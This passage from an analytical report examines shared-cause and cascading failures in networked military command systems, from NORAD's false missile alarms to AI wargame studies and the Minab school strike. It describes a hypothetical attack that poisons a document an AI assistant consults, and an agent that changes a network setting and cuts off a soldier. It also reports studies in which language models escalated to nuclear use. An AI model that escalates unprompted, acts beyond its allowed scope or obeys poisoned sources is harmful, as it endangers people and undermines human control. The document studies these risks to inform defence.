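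Variety may also disappear where it would be useful. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study firms that compete to hire and can all rank applicants with the same algorithm. Each firm may do better by adopting the more accurate algorithm, yet the firms together can end up with worse hires than if they had kept their own less accurate methods. By contrast, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk there.

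Neither result applies directly to air defence, where sites on the same side do not compete for targets. But the incentive is similar, because a command that chooses the best model for itself has little reason to consider what the force loses when every command makes the same choice. Unlike a labour market, though, an armed force has leaders who can order its commands to use different models.

### An enemy who chooses the cause

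All of these calculations treat failures as random. But an enemy who finds an input that a shared model gets wrong can save it for the day of an attack and use it everywhere the model is used at once. The chance of a total failure then depends on whether the enemy can find such an input, not on how often one occurs naturally, so a spotless peacetime record is weak evidence that the system would withstand an attack.

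Sharing a model also gives attackers more to gain from finding a weakness. A single weakness is enough to silence ten sites that share a model, whereas an attacker might need to find as many as ten if the sites ran unrelated programs. Buying several models makes an attack harder, but perhaps by less than the number of models suggests, since models that make similar mistakes may be vulnerable to similar attacks.

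In *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network*, Finch expects hostile states to target the models that CJADC2 depends on. Some models also need training data from less secure networks, which Finch says gives attackers a second way in. Finch works for Everfox, a security company, so the article is partly advocacy. The reasoning is still sound, but it is not evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

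### One update and two satellite networks

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but they included many that airlines, hospitals and banks depended on. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in about 80 minutes, but many machines could no longer start properly and staff had to repair them by hand.

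Computers at hospitals and airlines crashed in the same hours because they ran the same security software, and a faulty update reached all of them before anyone had seen it fail on a few. This is an unusually clear example of a common-cause failure, since the hospitals' crashes did not cause the airlines'.

The Viasat attack of February 24, 2022, shows that an enemy can choose both the cause of a shared failure and its timing. As Russian forces began their invasion of Ukraine, modems across Europe that used Viasat's KA-SAT satellite stopped working, including some belonging to Ukraine's defence establishment. Maggie Smith and Jason Atwell, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point soon afterwards, guessed that the attackers had sent the modems a corrupted update. Viasat later reported that intruders had entered its management network and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory.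 In both accounts, the attackers used the central channel that maintained the modems and left the satellite alone. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May.

Smith and Atwell draw a parallel with the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces, and argue that a decentralised system may be safer because access to one part does not give access to the rest. The attack supports their argument more clearly in how it worked than in how much harm it did. They quote a Ukrainian official, Viktor Zhora, who called it "a really huge loss in communications", but he later played down the military effect, explaining that the armed forces had other links. If so, keeping more than one way to communicate protected Ukraine.

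Ukraine then came to depend heavily on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Starlink has thousands of satellites, and units at the front have their own terminals, so a shell that destroys one terminal leaves the others working. But one company runs the whole network with the same software. On July 24, 2025, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, and SpaceX blamed internal software that ran its core network. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front. He reported another front-wide outage that September.

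Starlink is still an improvement for Ukraine, because a network that fails for a few hours a year is much better than modems that never work again. But while the terminals fail separately under shellfire, they fail together when the core software fails. The number of terminals is therefore a guide to how well the network can withstand shellfire, but not a software failure.

### The outages of November 2026

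Failures that happen close together need not share a cause. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), and a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The companies also said they had no evidence of a link.

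The known details fit that finding. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix it had started installing in the summer, while JPMorgan blamed a software bug that affected its own hardware. Independent failures sometimes cluster by chance, and a cluster looks bigger once people are watching for more failures. The same list includes a sign-in problem at the hotel chain Marriott, which might have attracted little notice in a quieter week.

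The NSA said its outage happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked it to urgent fixes that software companies had issued in October for flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. He said that some systems did "not come back up" after patching. One alert can lead thousands of organisations to change their systems in the same few weeks, and some of those changes will go wrong. That would be a weak common cause, since the organisations would share only a deadline. Clayton's account is evidence of this only at the NSA, and the Microsoft defect dates from before the alert.

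## Failures that spread from one system to the next

In a cascade, the failure of one part causes the next to fail. A cascade can look just like a common-cause failure from outside, because in both cases several parts fail within minutes of each other. But engineers address a common cause by replacing or diversifying whatever the parts share, whereas they address a cascade by cutting or slowing the link between the parts.

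On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, put false missile counts on screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American nuclear bombers, and then at the Pentagon's command centre. Both posts took their messages from the same faulty machine, so the Pentagon's screens would have been wrong even if SAC's had been right. The errors at the two posts had a common cause rather than cascading from one to the other.

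The false alert then set off a chain of responses. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the Pentagon's duty officer called an emergency conference, which led Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) adds that the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

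Three things can spread from one system to the next. A loss of service spreads when one system depends on another, as when a power cut stops a radio relay and leaves a headquarters without its only link. False information spreads when one system uses another's reports without checking them, and every machine may still seem to run normally. An intruder's access spreads when an account or connection that opens one system also opens the next. A careful intruder will keep everything working, so monitoring for outages may miss both the intruder and the false information.

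### Two networks that need each other

The best-known model of a spreading loss of service comes from physics. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, imagined power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need the stations for electricity. Their model works as follows:

1. Networks A and B have the same number of nodes, and random links join the nodes within each network. Every node in A depends on one partner in B, which depends on it in return.
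2. A random share of A's nodes fails, and their partners in B fail too.
3. A has lost links, so it breaks into clusters. The model counts only the largest cluster as working. All nodes outside it fail, along with their partners in B.
4. B breaks up as well, but in different places, because its links run differently. Nodes outside B's largest cluster fail and bring down their partners in A.
5. The failures pass back and forth until a round brings no new ones or nothing is left.

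Two interdependent networks, A and B, are fragile because a node can keep working only if it and its partner in the other network each belong to the largest connected cluster of their own network. A node in A's largest cluster can therefore still fail because its partner is cut off from the largest cluster in B.

If nodes have k links on average, the share that must survive the initial loss to prevent complete collapse is:

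single network: 1/k

interdependent pair: about 2.4554/k

With four links per node, a single network breaks up after losing 75 percent of its nodes, and the pair after losing about 39 percent. The pair also collapses much more abruptly. Solving the equations for four links per node gives these figures:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each network of a pair |
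|---|---|---|
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

Just before the collapse, about 31 percent of the nodes in the two networks still work, so their condition gives little warning. Near the threshold, the cascade can also slow almost to a halt before it resumes and destroys both networks, so an operator who saw the damage levelling off could not safely conclude that it was over. In simulations with 128,000 nodes per network, some runs stabilized and others collapsed completely from the same starting conditions.

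Hubs (nodes with very many links) usually help a single network survive random losses. Buldyrev and colleagues found that they make interdependent networks more vulnerable to such losses, partly because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. A major headquarters that relies on one data centre is in roughly that position.

### When connection does less harm, or helps

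In the original model, every node depends on the other network. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let some nodes work without it and found that with weak enough dependence, the networks decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. If every node in network B depends on network A, and both have the same average number of links per node, the decline is gradual when fewer than about 21 percent of A's nodes depend on B. Failures still pass back and forth, but operators have a better chance of noticing the decline and acting. This is an argument for giving most nodes a backup, such as a generator, even if the networks stay connected.

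The result depends on the layout, however. *Interdependent networks* assumes a random network, in which any two nodes may be linked at any distance. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) placed the nodes on a grid and linked each only to its neighbours. With this layout, any amount of dependence between the networks made the collapse sudden. A fully dependent pair of grids collapsed after losing about 17 percent of its nodes, compared with 41 percent for a single grid. A force that relies on short-range radios spread over a battlefield is closer to the grid, while one that uses satellite links is closer to the random network.

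Connection can also protect a network from overload. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) tests this idea on two real power grids in the southeastern United States and on simplified random networks. Each node has a limited capacity, and a node that exceeds it passes its load to its neighbours, which may overflow in turn.

In two linked random networks, raising the share of nodes linked to the other network from 0.05 to 7.5 percent cut one network's chance of a very large cascade by 70 percent, because the other network absorbed its excess load. Above this optimum, the risk rose again because the other network could send back its own overload and the extra links let the whole system carry more load. Small cascades became more common even at the optimum, and the largest cascades across both networks grew.

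Something similar could happen when headquarters send each other excess intelligence reports. Each would gain from some sharing, but if every headquarters chose the number of links that suited it best, the force as a whole could face larger failures. The 7.5 percent figure describes an idealised network with three internal links per node, so it is not a design target for a real one.

### Where command networks differ from the models

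The models' least realistic assumption for an armed force is that a cut-off group stops working. An artillery battery that loses its headquarters can still fire at what its own observers see. AFCEA's *Probing the Fragility of JADC2*, which uses an older name for CJADC2, quotes Mark Seip of MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, as saying that networked warfare can work if units can gather, process and share information locally. The models also treat each node as either working or failed, whereas Seip expects data "brownouts", in which some links fail and staff switch to slower ones.

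These differences make real forces seem sturdier than the models, but Seip worries that units get too little practice at working without communications. If a battery's crew has lost the skill to fight alone, losing contact would make the battery more like a dead node in the model, even if its equipment would let it keep fighting.

The models are also too optimistic in assuming that initial failures are random, since an enemy would probably attack the hubs. They leave out repair, and their sharp thresholds hold only for very large networks, not for ten air-defence sites or a dozen headquarters. The figure of 39 percent is therefore useless for planning. The broader finding that mutual dependence can make a collapse earlier and more sudden is more likely to apply to real networks, because it does not depend on the exact number of links.

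### The missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

NORAD's computers analysed reports from satellites and radars and sent the results to Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the radars built to detect submarine-launched missiles also reported directly to all these posts, so duty officers could compare NORAD's conclusions with what those sensors had detected.

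On November 9, 1979, test data simulating a mass attack entered NORAD's live warning display. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed discrepancies within a minute, and the command posts judged the attack false in under six minutes.

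Even so, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown concluded that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". That was true of the nuclear forces, which did not raise their alert level, but aircraft had already taken off because of the error.

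Press reports blamed the failure on someone loading the wrong tape. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that tests could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The main remedy did not depend on knowing the cause. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live warning system.

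The 1980 false alarms came from filler messages that NORAD constantly sent to check its communication lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. On June 3, SAC's screen showed two missiles, then 200, and a few minutes later 2,020 from another source. NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route and never showed the false numbers, so NORAD could not see the warning it was sending.

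SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines in case they needed to escape an attack. Duty officers soon concluded that the warning was false because the sensors had detected nothing, the sequence of numbers did not fit an attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. A fault that sent every post the same plausible number would have been harder to recognise.

False information can also reach people who have no sensor display. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a telephone call at 3 a.m. reporting a Soviet attack, and in a second call he was told that it involved 2,200 missiles. He was about a minute from calling the president when a third caller said that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980, which fits the time of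 the first call better because a false alarm began at 2:26 that morning.

After June 3, engineers added software to stop the error if it returned. On June 6, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault came back, the new software failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software. It also changed the filler messages so they no longer resembled attack warnings, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

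Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people caught the machine's mistake. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same alarms could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. His objection is persuasive because the officers relied so heavily on sensors showing no attack. The direct check was also incomplete, since data from several radars reached the other posts only through NORAD. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, later testimony on the same computers, found that false events had continued after the repairs.

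Officers at Strategic Air Command could check NORAD's conclusions against the sensors' reports, which reached them by a different route. A modern shared display could make this kind of check harder. If software merges all the reports into one symbol on a map, its users need a way to see the original reports. Adding sensors doesn't restore the check if their data all pass through the same program.

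### An intruder's access and the Army's new network

In an internal Army memo of September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, warned that intruders could gain lasting and undetectable access to an early prototype of NGC2, the Army's new command system. Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* reports that any authorised user could open all the prototype's applications and data, whatever their clearance or duties, and that the system kept no log of what users did.

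The Army also had not assessed the security of third-party applications on the platform. One application had 25 serious code flaws, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

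These weaknesses are worse in combination. An intruder can get in through a flaw in a minor application, then use a stolen account with broad permissions to reach everything else. Without logs, investigators cannot work out where the intruder went. However, the memo described weaknesses in a prototype and did not report a break-in.

Anduril, which led the work, called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of the process of finding and reducing such risks. Collins (2025) reported that the Army had resolved them.

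Developers normally find and fix flaws in a prototype, so the Army's reply is plausible. Palantir's reply covers only part of the problem, because an intruder could have entered through another company's application even if Palantir's own software was sound. None of the replies included test results that outsiders could check.

By August 2026 the Army was describing much stronger controls. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that officials said every application now went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it joined the system. During a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. Automatic isolation is the right kind of defence against access spreading from one system to the next. In the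 same exercise, some soldiers temporarily lost parts of the system because of connection problems, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use their tablets.

Meanwhile, the system kept growing. III Armored Corps was receiving it in September (DefenseScoop, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). In October, Anduril won a contract to extend it to more units (DefenseScoop, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026). The same month, the Army awarded $93.6 million to nine companies to build applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026). Each new application gives attackers another possible way into the system, so the reviews will have to keep up with the additions.

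### What AI speeds up and what it can slow down

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in power, water and other critical infrastructure, describes how AI can let failures spread along routes that a map of physical connections would not show. In one example, an attacker corrupts a document that an electricity company's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator approves it. The action strains neighbouring systems, while other automated tools reuse the false information and delay the repair. The example is hypothetical, but each step is credible.

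The same could happen in a military network whose agents act on each other's reports. NORAD's duty officers needed up to six minutes to reject the 1979 warning, but Agent Network is meant to offer commanders options within seconds. By the time a person had checked the sensors, several agents could have passed on a false report and redirected satellites or changed a strike plan in response.

AI also helps intruders spread. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defences, warned in September 2026 that attackers can now use AI to combine apparently minor flaws into a serious attack. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Stanton therefore no longer accepts delays in patching. An organisation that fixes only its most serious flaws may leave attackers a complete route through the minor ones.

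AI can also slow a cascade. Software could compare a warning with the original sensor reports much faster than a duty officer could, or isolate a suspicious application, as it did in the Army's test. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which limits what an AI system may do and connect to, requires human approval for some actions and provides a way to undo mistakes. These limits would help even with faults nobody had foreseen, but they would somewhat reduce the speed that armies want from AI.

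An automatic defence can cause an outage. Stanton gave the example of an agent that changes a network setting and cuts off an infantryman under fire. He wants operators to understand what an agent will do before they release it, and suggested testing its changes on a digital copy of the network. An agent could reasonably isolate a supply application on its own authority, because a unit can usually manage without one for an hour. Before cutting a radio link, however, the agent should ask someone who knows which troops are using it.

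## Escalation between opposing automated networks

Failures can also spread between opposing networks, even if they are not connected. Each side's sensors monitor the other side's forces, so whatever one network does becomes an input to the other. If both respond automatically, they form a feedback loop that nobody has designed or tested as a whole.

Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) gives a harmless example of automated escalation. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs to price the same textbook about flies. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, while the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each full round therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million in 52 rounds. The textbook's actual price rose above $23.6 million.

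When two networks each set their readiness as a multiple of the readiness they see in the other, readiness grows if the product of the two multipliers is more than 1 and fades if it is less. Suppose the invented country with ten air-defence sites responds with 20 percent more than it sees across the border, and its neighbour with 10 percent less. The neighbour's engineers may think they have built in restraint, but 1.2 times 0.9 is 1.08, so readiness on both sides doubles in about nine rounds. Neither side can work this out in advance, because each keeps its rule secret.

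### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The best-documented loop of this kind occurred in the American financial markets. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in 20 minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which reprints the regulators' summary, notes that the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using people as well as programs.

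The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. At 2:41 p.m. they began selling what they had bought, partly to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. If volume rises from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, a program set to sell 9 percent of volume raises its target from 900 contracts a minute to 4,500, even if no new buyer has appeared.

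In 14 seconds after 2:45 p.m., high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell 1.7 percent over about the same period. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Prices steadied when trading resumed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) calculate in *The Flash Crash* that the contract fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4 percent in the next 23. They conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

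Pauses did some harm in a second crisis, which affected individual shares. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data. A significant number of firms then left the market. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Each firm that stopped by itself thinned the market for those still trading, unlike the five-second pause, which had stopped all trading in the E-Mini at once.

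### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is the best-known proponent of the idea that something similar could happen between armed forces. He calls it a "flash war". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each side automates more of its responses, because a slower side may lose.
2. Neither side can test its systems against the other's real ones, which are secret.
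3. In a crisis, the two sets of systems therefore interact in ways that nobody has tried.
4. The exchange moves too fast for people to understand and stop it.

Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that stock markets have circuit breakers for such moments but battlefields do not. He repeated the comparison in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

Defense One's essay applies the idea to cyberspace. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's automated defences trace the intrusion and attack A's computers, and A's defences respond in kind. People on both sides may notice and want to stop, but whichever country stops first leaves itself open to the other's attacks.

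The comparison with markets understates some of the danger, because rival states have no shared rules for a halt and no authority that can stop both of their networks. All E-Mini trades passed through one exchange, which could halt every trader at once under rules they had accepted in advance. A state that pauses alone is more like the firms that stopped trading by themselves, but it may be under attack while it pauses. A missile strike also cannot be undone, whereas the stock exchanges could cancel the worst trades after the market closed.

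The comparison with automated trading exaggerates the danger in another respect, because most weapons are slow. Trading programs can respond to each other in milliseconds, while aircraft need minutes or hours to reach a target and ships may need days, which gives leaders time to telephone each other. A true flash war is most plausible in cyberattacks, jamming and close-range missile defence. Governments have also not disclosed any link through which a detection by one organisation automatically fires another's weapon.

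The systems known today therefore seem unlikely to escalate a minor incident into a major war at machine speed. A more realistic danger is a few minutes of automated action that leave leaders to deal with a sunken ship and an angry public. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania sees market circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading, as a promising model for military AI. A state could build a similar pause into its own network without other states' agreement, but this would be less risky if it knew that its rival's network would pause too.

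Escalation can also happen slowly, with people making every decision. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the concern that defence planners could come to rely on brittle and opaque AI recommendations. Most experiments so far concern this danger.

### What wargames and simulations have found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen. RAND recommended wargaming more scenarios and evaluating new operating concepts, as well as new weapons, for their potential to escalate a conflict.

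Researchers then began to use language models as the players. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each game, one model played all eight countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and that none de-escalated over a game. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback was the worst. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

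Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral, running the game ten times for each setting. Reducing the randomness of the model's output cut its average escalation score by up to 48 percent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

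Their results are encouraging for a careful user, although countries still escalated somewhat under every setting. But if a prompt of fewer than 50 words can more than halve a model's escalation score, the model's advice depends heavily on who writes the prompt, and two opposing headquarters will not write the same one. The language a model reasons in may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

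*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games, totaling 329 turns, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

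Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Testing the model only in open-ended games would have made it look much safer than it was.

Payne also included random accidents, in which the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. The player knew it was an accident, but to the opponent it looked deliberate. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower, though still extreme, level of escalation, and an accident turned it into a full nuclear attack. Of all the outcomes in these experiments, those two came closest to a war that neither side chose.

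*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. It put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, varying the wording and the country the model advised, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, less than 2 percent of answers recommended using nuclear weapons, but 8 to 22 percent recommended threatening to use them. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

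Nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of games but in under 2 percent of answers, partly because one figure counts whole games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gives two players some 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game itself, which had deadlines, aggressive opponents and a winner.

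These simulations may poorly predict the advice a model would give a real headquarters. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial", and a game that ends in victory or defeat gives players little reason to make concessions. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as private talks or asking for more information. A deployed system would also have its own instructions and documents, and officers could reject its advice. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) takes the sensible position that such experiments can suggest and test ideas but cannot replace history or studies of people.

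Jensen and colleagues also found that the models answered inconsistently, a result that depends less on realism. They put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent of the crisis questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again. Two commanders who asked the same model could receive opposite advice, and an opponent would find the response even harder to predict.

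### Incidents that cross domains

Joining systems increases the number of responses that one incident can set off. Suppose a neighbour's drone strays over the border of the invented country. If the ten air-defence sites work separately, one crew tracks the drone and telephones headquarters. A joined network might respond to the same detection by turning on the radars at all ten sites, moving launchers and jamming the drone's control link. Each of these steps is defensive, but the neighbour's network detects ten radars and a jammer starting within seconds of each other, which is also how an attack might begin.

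Escalation is most dangerous when it crosses from conventional to nuclear forces. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses the term "entanglement" for the ways the two depend on each other, including shared satellites and communications. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect nuclear missiles but also help defend against conventional ones. An enemy could attack these satellites just to get its conventional missiles through, and Washington might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that could justify a nuclear response.

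The United States intends to connect its nuclear command to its wider network. Fujimoto and Benz report that integrating nuclear command, control and communications was the fourth of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for JADC2, as CJADC2 was then called. That aim could cover anything from reserving bandwidth for nuclear messages, which would create little new entanglement, to running nuclear and conventional command on the same software, which would create a great deal.

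An enemy has good reason to attack a network that directs conventional strikes, and Chinese doctrine already favours attacking an opponent's systems. If the network also carries nuclear orders, an attack on it may look like an attempt to prevent nuclear retaliation. Extra routes for nuclear orders would make them harder to cut off, but a president who received the order to retaliate over a backup link would still have to judge why the main link had failed.

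According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to leave any decision to launch a nuclear weapon to people. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. These pledges are worthwhile, but they cover only the final decision. AI could still help produce the warning, the estimate of the enemy's intentions or the list of options that a leader sees before deciding.

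An accident involving AI could be particularly hard to explain to a rival. Fujimoto and Benz argue that a government may be unable to convincingly explain why its system failed, or to guarantee that the failure won't happen again. The rival would then have to judge, with little help from that government, whether the failure was an accident.

### How faster checking could prevent a war

Better information can also prevent an accidental war. During NORAD's false alarms, officers rejected the warnings because they could check them against the sensors. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had less information when a new satellite system reported with the highest confidence that the United States had launched five missiles. He distrusted the system and doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles, so he declared a false alarm. The satellites had registered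 sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

Petrov's decision is a good argument for keeping humans in charge, but it was an educated guess, and a different officer might have guessed differently. Software that quickly compared the satellite report with data from independent sensors could have given him much better grounds for his decision. Such software could also give leaders more time to think, provided they do not use the time saved to respond sooner.

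Horowitz (2026) argues that AI's effect on stability between nuclear powers will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. A country whose missile submarines would survive an attack can wait for a second check, but one that fears losing its whole arsenal in the first half hour has a reason to use the same AI to launch faster.

Automated checking is most useful where there is time for it. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, so taking ten seconds to compare sensors uses very little of that time. In a cyberattack, or when a missile is about to hit a ship, the defender may not have ten seconds.

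## Finding the cause of a failure and who must answer for it

People who investigate a failure may want to know which part caused it, who is responsible for it, or whether someone intended it. "Attribution" covers all three questions, and answering one may not answer the others.

On May 7, 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. CIA officers looking for a Yugoslav arms agency had picked the wrong building, and databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six, and the United States paid compensation. China never fully accepted that the bombing was an accident. The United States could explain the cause in detail, but China had little reason to trust the explanation because it came from the country responsible.

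In a joined network, an error can cause harm several organisations away from where it began. The best-documented recent example is an American strike on a school in Iran.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school also had a "vivid" website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

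The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the American records of foreign military sites, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command reportedly used that label to produce coordinates for the strike without checking whether it was current.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that an analyst had flagged the change years earlier, in 2019, in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

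Staff had further chances to catch the mistake just before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that reviewers normally look over such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. Target vetting, which is optional, also checks the intelligence behind a target. Nobody has said publicly whether Central Command used the image comparison or the vetting for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

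After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Just Security counts three strikes on the compound and asks whether anyone reassessed the target between strikes.

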